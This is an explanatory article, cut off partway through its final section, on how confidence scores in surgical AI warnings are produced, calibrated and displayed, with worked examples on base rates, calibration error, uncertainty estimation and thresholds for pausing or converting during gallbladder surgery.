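# Confidence scores in AI warnings during surgery: calibration, display and the surgeon's decision to act

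## AI warnings during surgery and what a confidence score means

Surgeons do many operations through small incisions, guided by live video from a camera inside the body. Software trained on recordings that experts have labelled can analyse this video during the operation to identify organs and instruments, recognise which step the operation has reached and flag possible dangers. Other programs analyse data from the patient's monitors, such as the blood pressure trace. A warning (or alert) is a message from any of these systems that a hazard may be present or that a safety condition may not be met. Some warnings include a confidence score, which is a number, label or colour that shows how likely the output is to be right.

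A confidence score is meant to help a clinician decide whether to pause, check or carry on. Whether it can do so depends first on what the number means, and an "85" on an operating room screen can mean several different things.

### What the systems show, and who sees it

Much of the research concerns laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the keyhole removal of the gallbladder. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and can mistake the main duct for it. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major bile duct injury at roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, describe an analysis of 252 of these injuries in which a visual illusion was the primary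 cause in 97% of cases. That makes the operation a natural place to try software that analyzes the same images the surgeon sees.

One kind of system assigns each pixel of the surgical video to a structure, such as the gallbladder or the cystic duct, and displays the result as an outline or a coloured area over the live image. GoNoGoNet, which Mascagni and colleagues describe, was trained on experts' markings of safe and unsafe places to dissect, and its overlay colours the two differently. An outline can change where a surgeon thinks a structure lies. *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery* reports a test, done on still images and not during surgery, in which more than half of the surgeons revised their marking of the sella (the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland) after seeing the AI's outline, and their accuracy improved.

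A different kind of system checks whether a safety condition holds at a decisive step. In gallbladder surgery that step comes just before the first clip, since the surgeon then cuts whatever the clips have closed. Guidelines ask the surgeon to establish the critical view of safety (CVS) first. It has three criteria:

1. The hepatocystic triangle is clear of fat and fibrous tissue. This is the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the underside of the liver, as *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* defines it.
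2. The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, the fibrous sheet between it and the liver. Stray ducts or arteries may run there, according to *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder*, and a surgeon who has not exposed the plate can injure them.
3. Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder. They should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery.

Surgeons often believe that they have reached this view when they have not. In video audits cited by Mascagni and colleagues, only 9% to 16% of procedures had a correct CVS. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) describes a program that checks whether the surgeon has reached the CVS. It scores the video once a second and confirms the CVS when the score has stayed at or above a threshold for three seconds. Otherwise, it prompts the surgeon to verify the view. Even a confirmation is only advisory, and the surgeon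 still has to inspect the anatomy before clipping. So far, the program has been tested only on recorded video.

Forecasts of a physiological event go to the anaesthetist rather than the surgeon. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product from Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the arterial pressure wave and displays a number from 0 to 100 that rises with the likelihood of low blood pressure in the next 15 minutes. By default, "low" means a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least one minute, according to the clearance document of the US regulator, the FDA (2023). The anaesthetist is the natural recipient because they manage the patient's circulation during the operation. Findings about anaesthetists and their monitors may not apply to a surgeon whose eyes and hands are busy operating.

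### How common such tools are

In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons from 19 countries, ranging from residents to consultants. Most (79.2%) had never used an AI tool during an operation, while 9.4% had done so rarely, 9.4% sometimes and one person (1.9%) often. Experience made no significant difference. The surgeons also viewed pairs of still images from robotic operations on the oesophagus, with and without an AI overlay, and rated the usefulness of five AI functions from 1 to 5. Anatomy recognition had the highest mean rating (4.57), followed by risk detection (4.45), while guidance on decisions averaged only 3.51.

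The sample is small, and recruitment began at a single course on minimally invasive techniques, which probably attracted people who like new technology. If so, the true share of surgeons who have never used such tools could be higher. Lünse, Wisotzky and colleagues (2026) found wider use of AI in a larger survey, *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery*. Of 323 surgeons in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 58.5% used AI occasionally and 28.2% regularly. But the question covered any AI, and the leading uses were speech recognition and chatbots. Only 35.6% named the operation itself as a promising area for AI in the near future. The surgeons answered in the summer of 2025, and fewer than one in ten of those invited responded.

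Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on anatomy and safety models for gallbladder surgery, published up to August 2026. Twenty-four had reached only offline or internal testing, six had shown that a system can run in a working operating room, and one followed a system after its introduction in three hospitals. In that last study, 15 of 18 surgeons had better CVS scores with the system, but there was no comparison group. None of the 39 reports showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. Surgeons have only recently begun to operate with a live confidence score on the screen.

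### Four numbers that look alike

A score of 85 on the screen would be most useful if it meant an 85% probability that a hazard is present, so that 85 of 100 moments like this one would turn out to be hazardous. A clinician can weigh that probability against the drawbacks of pausing. A CVS model, however, typically outputs the probability that a criterion has been met, so a high value is reassuring and the remainder is the probability that the criterion is unmet. The probability that all the criteria are met can also be much lower than the probability for each one. Xiang and colleagues build their score from the product of the three criterion probabilities. If each is 0.9 and the three are independent, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one criterion is unmet.

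A number attached to an outline usually expresses the model's certainty about where a structure lies. A model may assign 95% to the pixels inside the line it has drawn around the cystic duct, but another duct could still run behind them in the fat. Cosma and colleagues stress that recognising what is visible does not establish the course of a hidden duct. The edge of a visible duct is also hard to define exactly. In one study that they review, human annotators' outlines of the cystic duct and artery overlapped by 70% (the area they shared, divided by the whole area they covered), and the model's overlap was 65%. Because annotators disagree about where the border is, a model's certainty there can hardly mean more than agreement with them.

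Other scores are indices of severity or risk on a scale that somebody chose. The blood pressure index is one of these. The regulator's summary in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software* calls it "an index related to the likelihood" of an event, with an alarm above 85. A higher value means more risk, but 85 need not mean an 85% chance of an event. The index is easy to mistake for a probability, even for researchers. *A comparison between invasive and noninvasive measurement of the Hypotension Prediction Index* describes it as "indicating the probability of forthcoming hypotension".

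Finally, a number can express how uncertain the estimate itself is. Two estimates might both put the chance of a hazard at 30%. One comes from a clear view, and similar models trained on slightly different data would all give estimates between 25% and 35%. The other comes from a field full of smoke, and the same models would give estimates ranging from 5% to 70%. In the smoke, it is sensible to clean the lens and look again before giving the 30% any weight. Cosma and colleagues recommend that a system withhold its output when image quality or certainty is too poor. This is called abstention, and it leaves the judgement to the clinician. They add that surgeons should never read a missing output as evidence that the field is safe.

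All four numbers depend on somebody's judgement of the right answer. Three experts rated each video that Xiang and colleagues used, and the majority decided on each criterion. In 135 (27%) of the 495 training videos that failed, one rater thought the CVS was sufficient. An "80% probability of CVS" therefore means, at best, an 80% probability that most of a small panel would judge the CVS sufficient.

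### Errors and base rates

Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that a warning system flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of warnings that are true. The base rate is how often the hazard occurs among all the cases the system checks. The PPV depends on the base rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity, so it can change greatly even when those two stay fixed.

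Cosma and colleagues discuss one example, a detector for the common bile duct. The published percentages imply a test on 499 short clips, of which 468 showed the duct. The detector found it in 465 of those, a sensitivity of 99.36%. It also reported a duct in 25 of the 31 clips without one, so its specificity was only 19.35%. Overall accuracy was 94.39%, but a program that reported a duct in every clip would have scored 93.8%. The PPV was 465 out of 490, or 95%. If only 100 of 1,000 clips showed the duct, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 99 correct reports and 726 false ones, and the PPV would drop to 12%.

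How often a warning is right therefore depends heavily on which event is defined as the hazard. Audits suggest that a missing CVS is common, while a major bile duct injury happens in fewer than four operations in a thousand. Even a mediocre model can be right most of the time when it warns of a missing CVS, but most warnings of a major bile duct injury will be false unless the model's specificity is extraordinarily high.

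Errors also affect the people who receive them. Alert fatigue is a slower or less frequent response to warnings after exposure to many false or unhelpful ones. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or rely on its lack of output, even when other evidence contradicts it. Xiang and colleagues regard automation bias as the main human risk for a system that confirms the CVS. A false confirmation arrives just as the surgeon is about to clip, and it matches what the surgeon already hopes is true.

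### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Discrimination is how well a model ranks hazardous cases above safe ones, regardless of the exact scores it gives them. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a hypothetical system might check 100 moments, ten of them hazardous, and give only two different scores.

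| Stated probability of a hazard | Moments | Actual hazards | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 60% | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

The ranking is good, with eight of the ten hazards in the small group with the high score. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn hazardous case scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting half. Here the AUC is 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the probabilities are badly wrong, and a surgeon who took the 60% at face value would stop 80 times for two hazards.

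Readers can also mistake the blood pressure index for a percentage. In intensive-care patients on renal replacement therapy, *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* reported an AUC of 0.89, so the index ranked risk well. If it were a calibrated probability, at least 85% of the alarms at 85 or above should have been correct, but the PPV was 54.7%. These were not surgical patients, and the manufacturer's label does not present the index as a percentage.

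A system that gave 10% at each of the 100 moments in the table would have the opposite fault. It would be perfectly calibrated, because ten of the moments are hazardous, but it could not distinguish them from the other 90. Poor calibration is usually the easier fault to repair. In the example, replacing 90% with 40% and 60% with 2.5% makes the stated probabilities match what happened and leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

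## How a model's output becomes a calibrated probability

Replacing 90% with 40% is easy in a table of 100 moments. A working system calculates the percentage on the screen in a series of steps, and several of them can make it differ from how often the system is right.

### From a video frame to a percentage

A neural network turns the colour values of a video frame into one or more raw scores, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no question, the program converts the logit z into a probability p with the sigmoid function:

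p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2, so a logit of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a logit of −2.2 gives 0.10.

Entrants to the SAGES CVS Challenge, a competition organised by an American society of endoscopic surgeons, had to give a probability for each of the three CVS criteria. One criterion can hold while another fails, so a network can use a separate sigmoid for each. Networks usually use softmax when only one answer can be right, as with the current step of the operation. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the results always add up to 1, one step may get most of the probability even when the camera is pointing at a surgical drape.

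To draw an outline, the network computes a probability for every pixel, and the program usually encloses the pixels above 0.5. To show a single percentage for the whole structure, the program has to combine those probabilities. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a "certainty score" that averages the pixel-wise certainty over the structure. Suppose an outlined duct has 1,000 pixels, 900 in the middle at 0.98 and 100 along the edge at 0.55. The screen would show 94%, although the probability is only 55% at the edge, which matters most to a surgeon about to cut beside the duct. If the outline includes only pixels above 0.5, the average will always be above 50%, even when the whole outline is wrong.

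The uncertainty reported for a stretch of video depends on how the scores for its frames are combined. *Active Learning using Deep Bayesian Networks for Surgical Workflow Analysis*, a 2018 paper on choosing which surgical videos experts should label, considered both the mean and the maximum of the frame uncertainties. The mean favours videos that are uncertain throughout, while the maximum favours those with a single very uncertain frame. A warning system that displays the mean over a minute could therefore hide a second of high uncertainty.

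### Why trained networks tend to be overconfident

Whether a sigmoid or softmax output of 0.90 is right 90% of the time depends on the training, because neither function guarantees it. Developers commonly train a classifier to reduce the log-loss, which for each case is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.90, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. By making the logits larger, training can therefore keep lowering the loss on cases the network already classifies correctly. A large network eventually gets almost all its training cases right, so near-certainty is justified on those cases. On new cases it makes more mistakes but its logits are just as large, so its outputs overstate how often it is right.

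Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, describes how a network can overfit the loss without overfitting the classification error. Its accuracy on new cases holds up while its probabilities get worse, which helps to explain why modern networks are both more accurate and more overconfident than earlier ones. Li, Shenoy and Prasanna (2022), in *Surgical Phase Recognition in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, warned that transformers, the type of network behind many recent video models, can also be overconfident, and that an overconfident prediction leaves less chance for a human to intervene.

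Some training choices distort the probabilities more directly. Hazards are rare, so developers often give them extra weight to stop the network from ignoring them. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network to outline blood vessels in photographs of the retina and gave vessel pixels a weight of four in one part of the loss. If that part were the whole loss, the best output for a pixel with a 10% chance of being vessel would be 31%, because the weight turns odds of 1 to 9 into 4 to 9. The network finds more vessels this way, but its output no longer matches how often such pixels are vessel. Training for overlap with an expert's outline can also distort the probabilities. Alsaid, Shrestha and Abbas (2026), in *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision*, cite earlier work in which models trained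 that way were substantially miscalibrated.

### Measuring the gap

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the outputs into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. *UATTA-ENS* (2022), a paper on diabetic eye disease, gives it in this form:

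ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total number of cases. Suppose a system has issued 1,000 warnings, each with one of three stated probabilities, and experts have checked every warning.

| Stated probability | Warnings | True | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
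| 0.70 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.07, so the stated probability is off by seven percentage points on average, but the error is largest where a surgeon is most likely to react. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, is 0.20. *UATTA-ENS* recommends this measure for high-risk uses.

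A reliability diagram plots the same data, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so the points for a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point for 0.50 lies on the diagonal, the point for 0.70 falls below it, and the point for 0.90 falls further below, which is the typical pattern of overconfidence. A good diagram also gives the number of cases behind each point, since a point based on only five warnings can fall far from the diagonal by chance.

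Real systems produce a continuous range of probabilities, so whoever computes the ECE has to choose how to divide them into bins. Maganti used 15 bins. Overconfident and underconfident cases can cancel out in a wide bin, while a narrow bin may hold too few cases to give a stable frequency.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true warning and 0 for a false one:

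Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. The score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probability. The 1,000 warnings score 0.250, the same as if the system had assigned 0.50 to every one. Assigning 0.57, the overall share of true warnings, to all of them would have scored slightly better (0.245). Assigning each group its observed frequency of true warnings (0.70, 0.60 or 0.50) would have scored 0.239. Miscalibration therefore accounts for only 0.011 of the 0.250. The other 0.239 remains because each group contains both true and false warnings, and changing a group's probability cannot separate them.

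### Temperature scaling

The simplest widely used repair is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the sigmoid or softmax:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature T above 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Developers find T by minimising the log-loss on held-out cases with known answers, without changing the network.

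Setting T = 2 halves every logit, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A stated probability of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. A stated 0.70 becomes about 0.60, and 0.50 stays the same. The ECE of the 1,000 warnings falls from 0.07 to about 0.01. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the top group, where the stated probability is now 0.75 and 70% of the warnings are correct.

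A single temperature may not correct every confidence score. Lowering 0.90 to 0.70 would take a T of 2.6, while lowering 0.70 to 0.60 would take 2.1. No temperature can change a score of 0.50, so if only 30% of the warnings with that score had been true, temperature scaling would not have corrected the error. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to the logit and can correct such a shift. In images, the confidence pattern may differ between regions. Alsaid and colleagues fitted separate temperatures for the edge of a breast lesion, its interior and the background, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.0201 to 0.0095.

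How much temperature scaling helps depends on how poorly calibrated the probabilities were beforehand. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, report that temperature scaling cut the ECE by 85% to 95% in every network they tried in their earlier work on cervical cells. In Maganti's retinal images, the ECE was already low at 0.035, and scaling raised it to 0.043 with one method of estimating uncertainty and to 0.039 with another. Maganti fitted the temperatures on only four images and did so by minimising the log-loss, which does not guarantee a lower ECE.

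The correction also depends on the labels in the held-out set. Penso found that calibration is more sensitive than training to wrong labels. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but one label in ten is wrong at random. Its measured accuracy will be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and recalibration will wrongly pull the 95% down towards 86%. This matters for surgery because disputed labels are common in CVS data. A temperature fitted at one hospital may also be wrong at another. Conformal methods instead use held-out cases to set a threshold with a stated limit on the error rate.

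### What a low calibration error leaves open

For a yes-or-no warning, temperature scaling keeps all cases in the same order. In the example, the AUC is 0.58 both before and after, not far above guessing, even though the ECE has dropped to 0.01. A rule that sends the 500 least certain warnings to a human picks the same 500 either way. A fixed cut-off does behave differently: a system that alerts above 0.80 would have shown 200 of these warnings before scaling and none after, so its developers would have to set the cut-off again. (With three or more possible answers, scaling keeps the order of the answers within a frame but can occasionally change which of two frames looks more certain.)

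In Maganti's test on retinal vessels, the chance that a wrongly classified pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one was 0.722 for one method and 0.881 for another. Temperature scaling changed neither figure.

A model can be better at ranking its predictions by confidence and still be worse calibrated. Albzour and Lam classified 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal, and compared the better of two networks with an average of both. Accuracy did not differ significantly. When they sorted the predictions from most to least confident, the first error came after 18.3% of the list for the single network and after 72.8% for the average. A laboratory that wanted to refer only doubtful cells to a human would much prefer the average, but the average had a worse ECE (0.0339 against 0.0247) and missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single network.

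A low ECE can also hide large differences in error rate between groups of cases. Of the 200 warnings with the highest confidence, 140 were true. Suppose that 100 of the 200 came from clear views, with 95 true, and 100 from smoky views, with 45 true. A recalibrated figure of 70% would be correct for the 200 together, but too low for the clear views and too high for the smoky ones. The surgeon, who can see the smoke, would have reason to distrust the figure.

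Background pixels also distort the ECE for outlines, because most pixels in a frame lie outside the structure of interest and are easy to classify. If 95% of pixels are background with perfect probabilities, and the probabilities in the remaining 5% are 0.30 too high, the ECE is only 0.015. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026), on brain tumour scans, cites earlier findings that a calibration figure for the whole image can miss failures confined to one part of it. For example, Alsaid and colleagues' best model drew a lesion in 5 of 20 ultrasound images that contained none. Recalibration halved the ECE but left every outline unchanged, including those of the false lesions.

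### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model was trained on too few similar images (epistemic uncertainty).

Even experts find some frames ambiguous. In examples from *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), expert raters disagreed at the transitions between steps of an operation and over the exact outline of instruments. More training data would not remove this ambiguity, though a better view sometimes would. Unfamiliarity arises with rare anatomy, a new camera or a step that appears only briefly in the training videos. *Meta-SurDiff* (2025), a paper on recognising the steps of an operation, names ambiguous frames and the uneven number of examples per step as its two sources of uncertainty. More examples would help with the second, but the surgeon cannot supply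 them during an operation and can only give the output less weight. Smoke may cause both ambiguity and unfamiliarity, since it hides the anatomy and makes the frame unlike those in the training set.

A single probability cannot tell the two apart. If a program obtains several probabilities for the same pixel or question, from different networks or from random variations of one, it can separate them with entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is. In bits, the entropy is

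H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. The entropy of the average probability is the total uncertainty. The average of the separate entropies is the part due to ambiguity. The difference between them, known as mutual information, measures disagreement and so indicates unfamiliarity.

Suppose four networks all give 0.50 for the presence of a duct. The total entropy is 1 bit and the average of the separate entropies is also 1 bit. The difference is 0 because all four networks give the same uncertain prediction. Suppose instead that two give 0.95 and two give 0.05. The average probability is again 0.50, so the screen would show 50% in both cases. The total entropy is again 1 bit, but each network's entropy is only 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of disagreement.

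The terminology is not settled. Alsaid and colleagues call the entropy of a single output an approximation to epistemic uncertainty, but the formula above measures epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between outputs, which requires more than one output.

Another approach is to measure directly how unfamiliar a scene is. Khan and colleagues describe a "scene similarity score", a percentage showing how closely the current view matches the training examples. Their study used invented percentages to illustrate the displays. Such a score could warn of a strange camera or an unusual field of view, but it could miss a duct in an unexpected place if the scene otherwise looks familiar.

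### Ensembles, dropout and evidential methods

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design that developers train separately from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and can differ elsewhere, so the spread of their outputs estimates the uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar inputs.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off random units in a network, normally only during training, to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version leaves it on during use and runs the same image through the network many times. It takes less computation to train than an ensemble, but *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites an argument that ensembles generally work better, because separately trained networks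 differ more from one another than random variations of one network do. The size of the spread also depends on how many units the designer switches off, so it is not a probability of error.

Test-time augmentation varies the image and keeps the network fixed. Maganti flipped and rotated each retinal photograph, ran the network on six versions and measured how much the answers varied. This located errors better (0.881) than 30 dropout passes (0.722) or an ensemble of five (0.833). The result may be specific to the task, since retinal vessels look like vessels at any angle. A keyhole view of the abdomen has a top and a bottom, and a network may rely on the liver being above the gallbladder, so developers of surgical systems would have to work out which changes to the image are harmless.

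Averaging repeated outputs changes their calibration because it pulls extreme values towards the middle. In Maganti's study, the ECE was 0.245 for a single pass and 0.035 for the average of 30 dropout passes. But Albzour and Lam started with networks they had already calibrated, and averaging made the ECE worse. So it makes sense to recalibrate the average before displaying it.

Evidential methods are designed to produce both a probability and a measure of its reliability in one pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each possible answer. In the usual form, the program adds 1 to each amount and divides each result by their total to get the probabilities. The uncertainty is the number of possible answers divided by the same total. Evidence of 7 for "hazard" and 1 for "no hazard" gives a hazard probability of 8/10, or 0.80, with an uncertainty of 2/10. Evidence of 79 and 19 also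 gives 0.80, but with an uncertainty of 2/100. *Uncertainty-Error correlations in Evidential Deep Learning models for biomedical segmentation* (2024) applies the approach to medical images. But the network learns how much evidence to output from its training data, so nothing guarantees that the amount will be small when the scene is unfamiliar.

A single pass is appealing because it is fast. On one graphics processor, Maganti's network took 0.08 seconds per image for a single pass, 0.86 seconds for six augmented versions and 2.65 seconds for 30 dropout passes. Surgical video often runs at 60 frames per second, so about 159 new frames would arrive in 2.65 seconds, and a surgeon could close the scissors in that time. The ensemble of five took 3.90 seconds, much more than five single passes should need, which suggests that some of the time was overhead. Faster hardware and smaller networks would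 shorten all these times, but processing time would still grow with the number of passes.

A program that scores the view once a second, as the CVS checker of Xiang and colleagues does, has far more time for each estimate than one that redraws an outline on every frame. Designers can also reduce the computation by restricting dropout to the last layer. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) did this for a robot handling chicken and beef tissue, and drew 100 samples for each estimate. The output of the earlier layers is the same for every sample, so in principle a program has to compute it only once.

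None of these methods detects every confident mistake. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then hides it. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) found that when image quality deteriorated, surgical segmentation models made confident errors that uncertainty scores missed. It proposes a separate monitor to catch these errors, but the number of alarms remains a limitation.

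### Calibration measured on surgical video

Most of the figures so far come from retinas, cells and ultrasound, and measurements on surgical video are scarcer. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest effort, a competition that used video of 1,000 gallbladder operations from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Twenty surgeons who had passed a competency exam labelled the operations. Thirteen teams took part, and the organisers scored their programs on how closely they matched both the experts' verdicts and the experts' uncertainty. Compared with earlier methods, calibration error fell by more than 80% and recognition improved by up to 17%.

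The gain shows that CVS probabilities can be better calibrated on varied video. But a surgeon cannot judge from a relative figure how far to trust a displayed 90%, because an 80% cut could mean that the error fell from 0.30 to 0.06 or from 0.05 to 0.01. Xiang and colleagues note that the competition scored single frames and left open how to turn them into a decision about the whole video. Even if the frame probabilities are well calibrated, that step can produce a poorly calibrated result.

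Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, used 71 recordings to train a program to identify tissue in the view from an optical trocar. A trocar is the tube through which instruments enter the abdomen, and the optical type has a camera inside so that the surgeon can watch the layers on the way in. The program assigned one of nine tissues to each of 28 sectors of the view. It used a set of decision trees working on colour rather than a neural network. Frame by frame, the label in each sector changed about 66 times a minute.

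The researchers tried to make the labels more stable with hidden Markov models, which combine the evidence from all frames with rules about which tissue can follow which. One version allowed steps to a neighbouring layer in either direction, and a stricter version allowed only steps to a deeper layer.

| Method | Accuracy | Label changes per sector per minute | Log-loss | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
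| Single frames | 0.600 | 66.2 | 1.350 | about 1.5 |
| Markov model, both directions | 0.625 | 10.4 | 4.003 | about 11 |
| Markov model, deeper only | 0.622 | 6.1 | 4.797 | about 70 |

The labels became steadier and slightly more accurate, but the probabilities became much worse. A log-loss of 1.350 corresponds to a typical probability of 26% for the correct tissue, and 4.797 to less than 1%. Using each tissue's frequency in the training recordings as its probability gave a log-loss of 2.060, better than either Markov model. A temperature of 70 is extreme, since in a choice between two tissues it turns odds of ten million to one into a probability of 56%.

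The likely cause is that a Markov model treats each frame as new evidence, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If ten independent frames each favoured one tissue by 70% to 30%, they would together justify odds of nearly 5,000 to 1, but ten near-copies of one frame justify little more than the original 70%. The researchers tried to discount the repeated evidence, but the settings they tested did not improve recognition. A learned form of smoothing gave better probabilities (log-loss 1.233) but left 43 label changes a minute. Their complete system, which blended the Markov output with the original probabilities, had the highest accuracy (0.646), but its log-loss of 1.693 was still worse than that of single frames.

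All of this was retrospective, and the smoothing used future frames, which a live system would not have. A live system that treated successive frames as independent would still count the same evidence repeatedly. Video sampling can also matter. In an example from *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, the same model's accuracy and PPV changed noticeably with resolution and frame rate. Developers therefore need to check the calibration of the number the surgeon will see, after all smoothing and averaging, at the frame rate used in the operating room.

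## When a given probability justifies acting

A calibrated score gives the probability of a hazard. Whether an 8% chance justifies a pause also depends on the delay or harm the pause could cause and the harm it could prevent, which the score does not measure.

### The action threshold

Let C be the cost of acting on a false warning, such as the time lost in a needless pause. Let B be what acting on a true warning saves, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. If the probability of a hazard is p, acting saves B with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. On average, it pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

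p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose that a bile duct injury does 50 times as much harm as a short pause, and that pausing on a true warning prevents it. Then C is 1 and B is 49, so pausing is justified when the probability is above 1/50, or 2%. Conversion (abandoning the keyhole approach and opening the abdomen) leaves a larger wound and slows recovery. If a needless conversion does 10 times as much harm as a short pause and B is still 49, the threshold is 10/59, or about 17%. (Subtracting the harm of conversion, rather than that of a pause, from the harm of the injury would make B 40 and the threshold 20%.) These weights are illustrative.

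Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, express this trade-off as odds. A doctor who orders a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of serious cancer accepts odds of 1 to 9, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who pauses at 2% is willing to pause 50 times to catch one hazard.

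A more precise probability is useful only if it could change what the surgeon does. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) scales the payoffs so that the expected gain from acting is p − t, where p is the probability and t is the threshold, and the gain from not acting is zero. Suppose the threshold is 2% for pausing and 17% for converting. Correcting the probability from 5% to 12% doesn't change the decision, since the surgeon should pause but not convert at either value. A much smaller correction, from 1% to 3%, does change it, because the probability rises above the threshold for pausing.

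### A warning that is usually wrong

Suppose the hazard is present in 1 of every 200 checks, and the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 20,000 checks there are 100 hazards, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 19,900 safe checks, giving 995 false warnings. Of the 1,085 warnings, 90 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 8.3%, or about one in twelve.

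An 8.3% probability that the warning is correct justifies pausing but not converting. Pausing saves 0.083 × 49 − 0.917 × 1, or about 3.1 units per warning, while converting would lose about 5.1. The surgeon should therefore pause even though the warning is probably false. Before the warning, the probability was 0.5%, too low to justify pausing at every check. When no warning appears, the probability falls to about 0.05%.

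A calibrated display would show this warning as "8%", which many people would read as "probably nothing", so a surgeon may ignore a warning that deserves a pause. An overconfident "90%" might well make the surgeon pause, but it would also seem to justify a conversion that does more harm than good on average.

Vickers and colleagues point out that nobody can use a prediction without a threshold. A 40% risk could not guide the decision about a biopsy if no one knew whether 40% was high or low. The display therefore needs to show the 2% threshold beside the 8% prediction, or the software can compare them and tell the surgeon to pause and check.

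Even clinicians who have time to study an image often override AI alerts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it called negative but only 84% of those it called positive. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the clots it reported. Some of those rejections were probably correct, so the figures do not show how many were mistakes. A radiologist has normally looked at the scan before rejecting a finding, but a surgeon who dismisses a warning because its probability is low may carry on without looking again.

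### Combining the score with what the surgeon sees

A surgeon who does look again has new evidence to combine with the warning. Bayes' rule gives the method, and it is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a finding occurs when the hazard is present than when it is absent. For the warning, it is 0.90/0.05, or 18. A base rate of 1 in 200 is equivalent to odds of 1 to 199. Multiplying these odds by 18 gives 18 to 199, which is again a probability of 8.3%.

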